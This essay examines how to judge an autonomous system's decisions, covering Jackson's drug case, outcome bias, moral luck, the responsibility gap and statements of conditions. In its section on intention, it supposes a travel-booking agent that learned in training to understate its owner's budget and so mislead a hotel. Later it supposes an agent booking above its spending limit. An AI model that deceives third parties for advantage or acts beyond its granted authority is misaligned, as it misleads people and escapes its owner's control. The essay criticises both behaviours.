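# How to Judge Whether an Autonomous System Made a Good Decision

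## What makes a decision good, apart from how it turns out

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a driverless taxi, a software agent that books travel with its owner's card, and an insulin pump that sets its own dose through the night. A hospital program that suggests a dose for a nurse to confirm is not autonomous in this sense, because the nurse approves each dose. Courts, regulators and ordinary users increasingly have to judge whether an autonomous system acted well in a particular case, and most of the standards available to them come from the ethics and psychology of human choice.

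A decision is the choice of one action from those available at a given time, not the outcome of that action. For example, the taxi brakes instead of swerving, the agent buys the refundable ticket instead of the cheaper one, and the pump halves the dose. A policy is the general rule or trained disposition that produces a system's individual decisions. The taxi's policy is its trained way of responding to obstacles, the agent's is a preference for refundable fares when its owner's plans look uncertain, and the pump's is a formula that links glucose readings to insulin. A policy and a decision can differ in quality. A formula that serves most patients well may still produce a bad dose for an unusual patient, and a reckless driving policy will still make the right decision at most quiet junctions.

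Suppose the taxi is moving slowly when a cyclist falls off the pavement into its path. It brakes at once and still breaks her leg. The result was bad, the decision to brake may well have been the best one open, and perhaps nobody is to blame. Now suppose the taxi runs a red light at an empty crossing. No harm came of it, the decision was bad all the same, and someone at the company may deserve blame for releasing the software. Whether the result was good, whether the decision was good and whether anyone is to blame are separate questions, and philosophers have technical names for the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) distinguishes axiological judgements, which rate states of affairs as good or bad, from deontic judgements, which rate actions as right or wrong, and both from judgements of responsibility, blame and praise. (Who, if anyone, answers for a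 machine's decision is a dispute of its own.)

A "good" decision can mean one that is permissible, the best available, or lawful. A decision is permissible if no moral requirement rules it out, and several incompatible decisions can be permissible at once, as when a doctor could reasonably prescribe either of two antibiotics. It is the best available if no other option open at the time was better, and lawful if it breaks no law. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. A taxi that crosses a solid line on an empty road to give a wobbling cyclist more room may break a traffic rule and still take its best option, while one that holds the posted limit past a school gate as the children come out may comply with the speed limit and still drive unacceptably. Anyone who praises or condemns a machine's decision should say which standard they mean.

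### Jackson's drug case

Decision makers rarely know everything that matters, so anyone judging a decision has to choose which facts to judge it by. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes how the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the person believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Parfit also defined a belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong if it would be wrong supposing the person's actual beliefs were true, however badly they fit the evidence.

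The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known test of these standards in the journal *Ethics* in 1991. According to Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011), Donald Regan had described a case with the same structure in 1980. Most of the later argument uses a version by Michael Zimmerman. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She knows that drug B would cure him partially and that without any drug he will have the complaint for life. One of the other two drugs, A and C, would cure him completely, and the other would kill him. The cure is A, but on Jill's evidence it is equally likely to be C.

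Let a complete cure be worth 100, a partial cure 80, the lifelong complaint 0 and death −1000. An option's expected value is the average of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so drug A's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450.

| Option | Possible results | Average on Jill's evidence | What would in fact happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | complete cure (100) or death (−1000), even chances | −450 | complete cure, 100 |
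| Drug B | partial cure (80), certain | 80 | partial cure, 80 |
| Drug C | complete cure (100) or death (−1000), even chances | −450 | death, −1000 |
| No drug | lifelong complaint (0), certain | 0 | lifelong complaint, 0 |

Jill ought to give drug A by the fact-relative standard, since it would turn out better, but she ought to give B by the evidence-relative standard, and this is surely the right verdict on her decision. She can't follow the advice to give John the drug that cures him, because she doesn't know whether that is A or C. If she picks A on a hunch, she has gambled with his life even if he recovers completely. The point is easier to see in a policy applied to a thousand patients like John. Giving them all B would partially cure every one of them, while picking between A and C each time would completely cure roughly five hundred and kill the other five hundred.

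The verdict does not depend much on the exact numbers. With the values above, Jill would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that A was the cure before its average value exceeded B's. Zimmerman's own figures are less extreme (50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial one, −100 for death), but with them the gamble still averages −25 and she would need to be more than 93 per cent sure. A further option could change the verdict. If a quick test could tell A from C, Jill could give the drug that cures and get 100 instead of 80 on the first scale. Testing first would then be the best decision, and giving B straight away a hasty one, as long as the drawbacks of testing came to less than 20 points. A decision maker who acts sensibly on poor evidence has still decided badly if better evidence was easy to get.

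In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman argues that the case refutes the fact-relative standard. He holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall. Jill is conscientious, and she gives B. But on the fact-relative standard she knows that B is wrong, since either A or C is certain to be better, so he concludes that the standard cannot be the right account of what she ought to do. A review of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that conscientious people normally avoid what they know to be wrong because they can normally find something permissible to do. Jill can't, so she may knowingly commit a small wrong for fear of committing a terrible one.

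Smith's objection is harder to meet, because she uses Zimmerman's own argument against his view. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated, in which case she might at worst lose the use of a foot, or he can choose between two treatments that might make her lose the use of a hand. He has no probabilities for these outcomes. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the worst outcomes, even though he knows this is wrong by the standard of expected value. If Jill's case refutes the fact-relative standard, then Harry's case refutes Zimmerman's standard and supports a rule of avoiding the worst case, which another example could refute in the same way. Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any single standard as the true account of obligation.

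She agrees that giving B, rather than gambling, is the wise choice, and on the reply made on behalf of the fact-relative standard, Jill should also give B. The disagreement is about which "ought" is fundamental. Someone who only wants to know whether Jill decided well does not need to settle it. They can judge her decision by the evidence-relative standard, and use the fact-relative standard to explain what Jill was trying to achieve and why she should look for better evidence. Harry's case does show, though, that when nobody could have had trustworthy probabilities, guarding against the worst outcome does not by itself make a decision bad.

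"Available evidence" could mean what the decision maker held, what was within reach, or what a diligent person would have gathered beforehand. Zimmerman answered Smith by narrowing it to the justified beliefs a person has actually formed. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* tests this against a jury that hears a defendant prove his innocence and convicts him out of unconscious racial bias. The obvious conclusion is that he had a right to an acquittal, because the evidence was in front of the jurors, but Zimmerman's view makes that hard to say. The same difficulty arises when a car's cameras record a pedestrian but its software fails to register her. If the judge counts only what the software worked out, every failure of perception becomes an excuse. It seems better to count what the system had and could have used in the time available, which is one reason a judge needs a written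 statement of conditions before reaching any verdict.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its outcome once they know the outcome. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it ended badly. The psychologists Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They gave raters all the relevant information that the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the thinking.

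In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

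The students may have imagined that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey used money and a fair roulette wheel in their third experiment. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Taking the $200 also scored lower when he learned that the gamble would have won him $300 (9.3) than when he learned that it would have won him nothing (15.1). Similarly, people who discover that drug A was the cure will tend to think less of Jill for giving B.

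The last experiment set the outcome against the quality of the decision. Each of 111 students read about a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them, and both received $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other had an unknown mix. For 58 of the students, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card makes the unknown deck look better. The partner who lost twice had therefore chosen more wisely than the one who won twice. Yet after two wins, 13 of these students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Willingness also followed the outcome among the other 53 students, who read about a partner who began with the ordinary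 deck.

In the second experiment, which examined causes of the bias, 41 students also rated the arguments for and against each decision. There was some evidence that they gave more weight to the arguments against a decision when it ended badly, though only for some of the physicians' decisions. In the fourth, Baron and Hershey kept only ratings from people who had said that outcomes should not affect their ratings. The bias remained, and it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

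Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, which is large for a psychology experiment. The study used a single scenario and had no group who judged the decision without hearing the ending, so it can't establish whether success inflates ratings or failure depresses them. Unlike in 1988, most participants thought that outcomes *should* count. Only 44 leaned the other way, and they showed the bias too. The public is therefore not just misapplying an evidence-relative standard it already accepts, and a society that wants to judge machines by that standard will have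 to argue for it.

Outcomes can be evidence of a decision's quality, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. If a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. People can also learn the odds in similar cases from a run of results, so a taxi company's collision record is evidence about its policy even when a single collision reveals little about a single decision. It is a mistake, however, to treat the result as further evidence once the judge has the information behind the choice.

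### Moral luck

Some philosophers would deny that it is always a mistake to judge a decision by its result. Bernard Williams (1976) and Thomas Nagel (1979) argued that everyday morality lets results count. For example, two otherwise conscientious drivers both forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, and one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled whether a child was there. This conflicts with what the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* calls the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Cases where the assessment is correct and the principle fails are called moral luck.

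Williams's main example is a lightly fictionalised Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint without knowing whether he has the gift. Williams thought only success could justify Gauguin's choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* rates this argument weaker than Nagel's. Nagel argues that luck affects people's circumstances, their characters and the causes that act on them, as well as how things turn out. If a judge must exclude everything due to luck, the area left for moral judgement shrinks "to an extensionless point". Anyone who excludes only results therefore needs a reason to stop there.

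A judge of decisions can stop there because the task is narrower than Nagel's. The judge takes Jill's circumstances as given and compares the options she had in them. Jill need not have earned her circumstances or her temperament for this comparison to be fair, and the result is not a verdict on her worth. Most of the literature on moral luck concerns blame. A person could accept all of Nagel's cases and still hold that the two drivers made the same bad decision about their brakes.

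The case for letting luck affect even blame is weaker than it first looks, because success and failure are often clues to what a person intended or how careless she was, and people may be responding to those clues. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that fit this explanation. Participants who compared two scenarios that differed only in outcome tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they thought the agent was more negligent. As a precaution, anyone judging a crash could imagine the same decision with a harmless ending and check whether the criticism still applies.

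Zimmerman adds that a driver who kills a child is responsible for more things than one who doesn't, but not to a greater degree. Critics reply that people do judge the first driver more blameworthy, and that his greater self-reproach seems fitting. Some part of that reaction should be kept. Williams wrote that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own would be strange if he felt only what a bystander feels. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice demands. The company whose taxi broke the cyclist's leg may owe her an apology and her medical costs even if braking was the best decision its car could have made. Providing them would not be an admission that the car should have done something else.

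Anyone judging a machine's decision has to set the result aside first and work out which standards made for people can apply to a machine. The judge then writes down what the system could know and do at the time, and compares its decision with what a suitable human would have done and with what moral principles require. Before reaching a verdict, the judge must also settle whose opinion counts and examine the reasons behind the choice.

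## Why standards made for people do not fit machines unchanged

Most standards of conduct are designed for people, who choose on the spot, see with ordinary eyes and act for their own reasons. A person's choice also settles only the case in front of her, and she can answer for it afterwards. None of this is quite true of a driverless taxi. Philosophers and engineers have used each of these differences to argue for new norms, and some of these arguments are stronger than others.

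### Time to think

A driver who swerves to miss a squirrel and kills a family in the oncoming lane has made a very bad decision, but hardly anyone would treat her as a criminal, because she was startled and had about a second to react. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that programmers and manufacturers cannot claim "the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". They chose the car's response long before any emergency, without urgent pressure, so they owe a better decision than a startled person would make.

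Lin works through what developers would have to decide about an animal on the road. The car usually can't hand control back in time, because some simulator experiments suggest that a distracted driver needs up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the traffic, and a typical accident leaves one or two. Braking hard may be safe unless a lorry is close behind. Hitting a squirrel may be safer than swerving, but hitting a deer can injure the people in the car. On an American road, swerving right may lead into a ditch and swerving left into oncoming traffic. Somebody has to judge how bad each result would be, and engineering measurements can't settle that. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, add that when developers make these decisions in advance, the public may expect the machine to behave acceptably whatever a human driver would have done.

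But an excuse reduces the blame for a decision without improving the decision. Swerving into the family's car was a bad choice for the startled driver and would be equally bad for a taxi. Lin's argument therefore removes only the leniency people show to someone who falls short of the standard for a good decision, and doesn't change the standard itself. The exception is any standard that allows for slow human reactions. A court that asks what a reasonable driver would have done gives that driver a second or so to react. A taxi that could have braked at once but took that long would pass the court's test when it should fail.

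Two philosophers doubt that a designer's time to think in advance helps much in a real emergency. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Nyholm describes Johannes Himmelreich's view that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall thinks that when someone is within the braking distance of a car in working order, the car's best option is always to brake hard. Lin's examples of wet roads and lorries following close behind count against the claim that this is always best. But even if Davnall is right, someone with time to think chose the rule "brake hard", and they may or may not be able to defend it.

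Menon and Alexander acknowledge that the argument does not cover systems that go on learning in use, which they thought infeasible in the short term. More generally, the designers of a trained system choose its examples, tests and release date, but they may never have considered the particular response that killed someone.

### Intention and conscience

Many standards for judging people depend on why a person acted. A shop assistant who quotes the wrong price by mistake has done something different from one who lies about it. If a software agent's owner sets a limit of $150, and the agent tells a hotel that the owner can pay no more than $90, it isn't obvious that the agent has lied, because it isn't obvious that it intended anything.

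*Should we stop killer robots* (Danaher, 2015) examines an argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement. They argue that programmers instruct machines step by step, so a machine could judge morally only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, which they think is impossible. They cite John McDowell, who held that any such list, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Danaher's main reply is that a machine can infer principles nobody wrote down by learning from large sets of sample cases. Language models have since made this reply more convincing. They learn in roughly this way, and Lu (2026) observes in *Meta-ethics and AI* that many people think they sometimes give good advice on everyday moral questions.

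Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also make an argument that does not depend on codes. They argue that even if weapons came to make moral decisions as good as a soldier's, it would still be wrong to deploy them, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, maintains that this argument is unsound. Danaher gives an example of what people would have to accept if they agreed with it. A soldier knows when he may attack, but he is slow and misreads the field, and he picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine has no grasp of moral reasons but picks a wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over a thousand attacks, the soldier picks 200 wrong targets and the machine picks 50, so anyone who prefers the soldier has to think his reasons are worth 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves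 and Jenkins have since conceded part of the difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant.

One could also look for the intention in the people who set the machine's goals. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that weapons inherit their goals from people, so a weapon can malfunction but cannot commit a war crime. On this view, morality and legality belong to the people and machines as a whole. This works well when a commander chose the goal, but less well for the booking agent, which may have learned to understate budgets because doing so got better prices in training. Perhaps nobody at the company meant it to mislead anyone.

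Even so, a judge can ask, without assuming the agent has intentions, whether it would have given the false figure if the true one had secured the same price. If it wouldn't have, its policy produces falsehoods when they are advantageous, which is largely what people's rule against lying is meant to prevent. The rule can still apply to machines if it is defined by behaviour across cases rather than by a guilty mind.

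Lu argues that standards of conscience would apply to a machine itself only if it could derive moral principles rather than merely apply those it was given, aim to do right because of those principles, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu denies that current language models can derive moral principles, because they only predict the next word of a moral sentence. This objection is strange because Lu's criterion concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, and Lu credits the Go program AlphaGo with insight even though it only calculates its chances of winning. Tests of a model's reasoning should settle whether it meets the conditions. Until a model passes, it is safer to apply standards of conscience only to the people who build and deploy it.

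### One decision, thousands of cars

Human drivers have their own habits, but every taxi in a self-driving fleet may run the same software. The other cars would then do what one car does at a junction in the same circumstances, so judging one decision also means judging a rule. Nyholm recalls a case that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996, in which the makers of a self-driving ambulance must program it either always to put a dying patient's speedy arrival first, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. A human driver could make that choice separately on each journey.

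Suppose that passing a parked van at 20 miles an hour, instead of 15, adds a one in ten million chance of hitting somebody who steps out from behind it. A driver who passes ten such vans a day for fifty years takes the extra risk 182,500 times, and the chance that she ever hits anyone because of it is under 2 per cent. A company with 3,000 taxis, each passing 200 vans a day, takes the risk 219 million times a year and should expect about 22 extra collisions. The driver can reasonably expect that the extra speed will never cause a collision, but the company can be almost certain that it will.

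Scale alone does not change which speed is best, because the time saved multiplies along with the collisions. If the time saved across the fleet doesn't justify 22 collisions, the time a single driver saves doesn't justify a one in ten million risk either. But the fleet's operator can know the total number of collisions, which the single driver does not, and the harm from a fleet can fall on the same people every time.

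Menon and Alexander imagine a car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it must hit someone. Total harm falls, but small people bear a larger share of the rest without having been asked. Menon and Alexander compare this with compulsory vaccination, which saves many lives but injures a few vulnerable people. They hold that anyone who moves risk from one group to another must explicitly justify doing so, even if total harm falls.

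Designers can share out an improvement in safety in two ways. Under "fairness in improvement", they try to cut every risk by a similar amount. Under "fairness in outcome", they cut the worst risks first and aim for similar levels of risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten pedestrians and four car occupants a year, and a new fleet could prevent four of these deaths. Ten people would still die each year under either policy, but the first would leave eight pedestrians and two occupants dead, and the second six and four. An investigator who looked at one collision at a time could not tell which policy the company had adopted.

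A decision can look best in a single case and still be unacceptable as a rule. In Lin's best-known example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is much more likely to survive, so hitting him seems to be the lesser evil. But if every car were known to follow that rule, it would punish riders for protecting themselves and give them a reason to stop wearing helmets. Such collisions are so rare that the rule might have little effect on helmet sales, but it would still be unfair.

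People already have standards for rules of this kind. Hospitals defend their protocols for sharing out scarce beds, and councils defend their speed limits. But nobody used to govern ordinary driving in such detail, and it now needs the kind of justification that people expect from a public authority.

### Different senses, different mistakes

In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode drove into a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, killing the man inside the car. An experimental Google car collided with a bus the same year. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm lists all three crashes. Sensors and software have changed a great deal since then, but the Tesla crash still shows that a machine can miss something an attentive driver would be unlikely to miss, such as a truck across the road.

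Danaher reports a useful way to sort such failures. A system makes an empirical mistake if it misses a relevant fact, a moral mistake if it gives the facts the wrong moral weight, and a practical mistake if it carries out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. The Tesla's mistake was empirical. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. The total number of mistakes could therefore fall even if some of the remaining ones looked absurd to people.

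Judging the car by what a reasonable person would have noticed is too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. It means blaming the car for missing the truck, but excusing a car that hits a cyclist on an unlit lane because no human could have seen him, even though its radar detected him. The evidence-relative standard is better because it judges the system by the information it had. Used alone, though, it would reward a company for fitting cheap sensors, since a car that detects less can be blamed for less. People don't choose their eyes, but a manufacturer does choose its car's sensors, so the judge should ask whether better ones were easy to get, as with Jill's quick test.

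In medicine, there may be no human to compare the machine with. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, although this meant more false alarms. A specialist with that record might seem overcautious, but the same record could be very good compared with no diagnosis, which is what many of those patients would otherwise get.

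### The responsibility gap

Matthias wrote about the cancer program because he wanted to know who is responsible for its false alarms. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternatives. With an ordinary machine, we can tell from the instructions who was in control. If a candle sets fire to the house in normal use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the maker is.

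When a machine learns from experience, it can be hard to hold its operator or programmer responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. In his other examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that has learned to gallop to save its battery knocks down a child. Matthias calls the problem in these cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and he didn't think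 traditional ideas of responsibility could close the gap.

That conclusion is too hasty in the case of the dog. Its maker couldn't predict the gallop, but could predict that a toy free to change its own gait might develop a dangerous one, and could have capped its speed. We don't usually excuse the owner of a real dog because he didn't know which visitor it would bite. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. For a taxi company it is surely the main point, because the company decides where the cars run, how much testing is enough and when to release the software.

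Matthias's argument also conflicts with Lin's, because designers who chose the car's response at leisure must have been able to predict and control it. Lin's account suits a car that follows hand-written rules, while Matthias's suits a lift that keeps learning. A system that a company trains, tests and then freezes before release falls in between. Its makers are fully responsible for training, testing and releasing it, and less directly responsible for each response.

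After the real crashes, people had little trouble deciding who should be held responsible. Google accepted partial responsibility for the collision with the bus, Tesla denied responsibility, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a settlement. Nyholm notes that many commentators thought Tesla and Uber had not properly faced legal responsibility, which is a complaint about enforcement rather than a missing concept. Matthias has himself moved in this direction, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

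Some harm will remain that even a careful company could not have foreseen. Matthias points out that people already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, but this addresses only the financial loss. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots, which are certain to make some mistakes, should be able to interpret and respond to human expressions of blame. Such a robot might improve, but a bereaved family could still reasonably feel that nobody had been held accountable. Even when nobody can be blamed, a judge can still find that the rover chose a bad route.

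### The reasonable machine

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott would keep far more of the existing standard. Manufacturers often have to pay for the harm a defective product does even if they took every care, whereas an ordinary person pays only if she was negligent, meaning that she failed to act as a reasonable person would. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott proposes that once a supplier has shown its machine to be safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's accidents by negligence too, examining what the machine did rather than how its makers designed it. Later, when machines are generally the safer drivers, he would hold people to the standard of a reasonable machine.

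Abbott's proposal has a good answer to the worry about intention, because negligence depends little on a person's state of mind. A clumsy driver who does her best is still negligent if her driving falls below the required standard. British law on automated vehicles also uses a human standard, that of the careful and competent driver. But a court that examines one act at a time can't detect a fleet that avoids tall people but hits short ones, since each collision may look reasonable by itself. Detecting that pattern requires examining the design, which Abbott's test sets aside.

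Another reason to resist new norms is that the usual examples are strange. Much of the debate borrows from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that discussion has focused mostly on how to program cars for accidents. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* ranks many other design choices as far more important morally, and Himmelreich, in *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, calls extreme situations a distraction. The trolley cases also leave out risk and fault, which ordinary traffic law already deals with. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the cases treat outcomes as certain, although a car faces only risks, and that they set aside legal and moral responsibility. Kamm and Antti Kauppinen add that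 everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, whereas on a road it can be fair for a person who recklessly caused the danger to bear more of it.

Geoff Keeling defends the dilemmas as idealisations. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly, and a dilemma that never happens may likewise help people work out their priorities. This seems right, but it supports only a modest use of such cases. A standard that doesn't settle a dilemma about two motorcyclists may still be adequate for most of what a taxi does in a year.

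Himmelreich thinks the hard questions about self-driving cars arise at crosswalks rather than in trolley problems, and that a city or a society has to agree on the answers because they balance everybody's interests. When a pedestrian stands at the kerb looking at her phone, human drivers slow a little and try to catch her eye, and no written rule states how long they should wait. A company has to settle how its whole fleet will handle such cases, by programming or by training. Everyday cases may not need new principles, but they need far more exact answers than anyone has had to give before.

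### What carries over

Engineers also want that exactness because they can check a system only against something specific. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, discusses the difficulty of specifying and verifying ethical behaviour, and the challenges machine ethics poses to moral philosophy. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, find the criteria still unclear for systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. People may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but they would be slower to accept it from a machine. A system that learns this way can offer no real justification beyond having maximised its reward.

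Knoks and Slavkovik borrow some distinctions from metanormative theory, the study of what standards of all kinds have in common. *Right*, *wrong* and *forbidden* sort the available actions, and an action is either wrong or it isn't. *Good* and *better* come in degrees and depend on the alternatives. *Fitting* and *justified* apply to a person's response, including her reasons. Suppose two people give the same sum to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. The donations do equal good, but only the first donor's response is fitting. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the deaths in this example but not the doctors' eye colour.

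Human standards that apply to actions transfer to machines. Running a red light is forbidden, and braking is better than swerving into a crowd, whoever or whatever is driving. The facts that count for and against an action, such as a child's presence in the road, are also the same. But designers need to take care when they turn a prohibition into a reward, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a numerical penalty. People who call an action forbidden usually mean that a faster journey can't justify it.

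Standards of reasonable care should make no allowance for panic or human reaction time in a machine that has neither. They should also take into account what the system's sensors detected and the manufacturer's choice of those sensors. When a rule refers to intention, as the rule against lying does, a judge can often ask instead how the system behaves when the incentives change. Sincerity and mercy are harder to apply to machines, because people care whether the other party means it. Lu expects theories of ethics built around human beings to need substantial revision if machines ever acquire a moral outlook of their own, but most decisions by autonomous taxis or insulin pumps can be judged without that revision.

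Traffic courts were built to look at one driver and one collision at a time, so autonomous systems need two new rules. First, a company should have to state how its policy distributes risk among the people its machines meet, and a public body should have the power to reject that distribution even if total harm has fallen. Second, if a system keeps learning after release, the company, its insurer and the regulator should agree beforehand who will explain a bad decision and who will pay for it.

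## Stating the conditions under which a decision is judged

A driverless taxi that stops in the middle of a motorway may have made a terrible decision or the best one available. Nobody can say which without knowing what its sensors had detected and whether it could have reached the hard shoulder. A statement of conditions records what the system knew or could reasonably have found out, which actions were open to it, what it had authority to do, whether it was inside its operational design domain, and when the decision began. People who disagree about a decision have often assumed different conditions without noticing. Ideally, the person writing the statement does not yet know how the case ended, because outcome bias may affect which facts seem worth including.

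### What the system knew or could have found out

Military courts have long had to judge decisions made on poor information. In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and expected Soviet troops to follow him. He ordered his men to remove the population of Finnmark and destroy houses, roads and harbours that the enemy could use. The Soviets never pursued him in force. In its 1948 judgment in the Hostages Case, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction looked unnecessary in retrospect. But it held that it had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and it acquitted him on this charge while convicting him on others.

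The Rendulic standard is an evidence-relative standard in legal form. Its weakness is that a commander judged only on how things appeared to him does better in court by not looking too closely. Later law addresses this. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. In the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

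Suppose a commander intercepted a message that placed an enemy headquarters in a farmhouse, and he shelled it. A family was inside, and the headquarters was elsewhere. If he was under fire from that direction and had no way to check, the decision may have been reasonable. If nothing was urgent and he had a drone that could have flown over the house in ten minutes, it was a bad decision, even though he believed the same thing about the house.

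The statement for a machine should therefore list separately what its sensors recorded, what its software inferred from those data and what further information it could have obtained in time. For example, an insulin pump might receive a glucose reading twice as high as the one before. If the reading is right, the patient needs a large dose, but if the sensor has slipped, that dose could kill him. When the pump can take another reading within five minutes, giving the full dose at once is a bad decision, even if the first reading turns out to be correct. Missing information doesn't excuse a decision if the pump should have gathered it. But the pump doesn't have to collect readings for an hour, because the patient's condition may get worse during the wait. How much checking to expect depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do.

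### Options, authority and operating limits

Stopping in the motorway lane was a bad decision if the taxi had a clear hard shoulder beside it, but it may have been the best the taxi could do if its brakes were failing and there was no hard shoulder. If the taxi could physically have pulled over but its software had no manoeuvre for doing so, the statement of conditions should still list pulling over as an option and note that the company left it out. Otherwise a company could improve its cars' record by giving them fewer choices. The statement should also list waiting and asking for help, which are easy to forget because they look like doing nothing.

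Authority is what the owner, the operator and the law permit the system to do, which may be much less than it is able to do. Suppose the software agent that books travel finds a quiet room for $170 next door to its owner's meeting. Booking it is a good decision if the agent's limit is $200, but a bad one if the limit is $150, even if the owner would have agreed. The limit was hers to change, and the agent could have asked her. Acting within its authority doesn't by itself make an agent's decision good, since an agent with $200 to spend can still choose a bad hotel.

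The operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. It can change quickly. In 2026 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published a recall of 3,791 Waymo driverless taxis because they could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet, so by 20 April it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps.

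If one of these taxis drives into a flooded road during a storm, the bad decision under the old limits was to enter the water. If the storm exceeded the new limits, continuing to drive in that weather was an earlier bad decision. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it addressed problems around construction zones, and it told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway journeys on 25 June. A journey that was outside the domain in early June could therefore be inside it by July.

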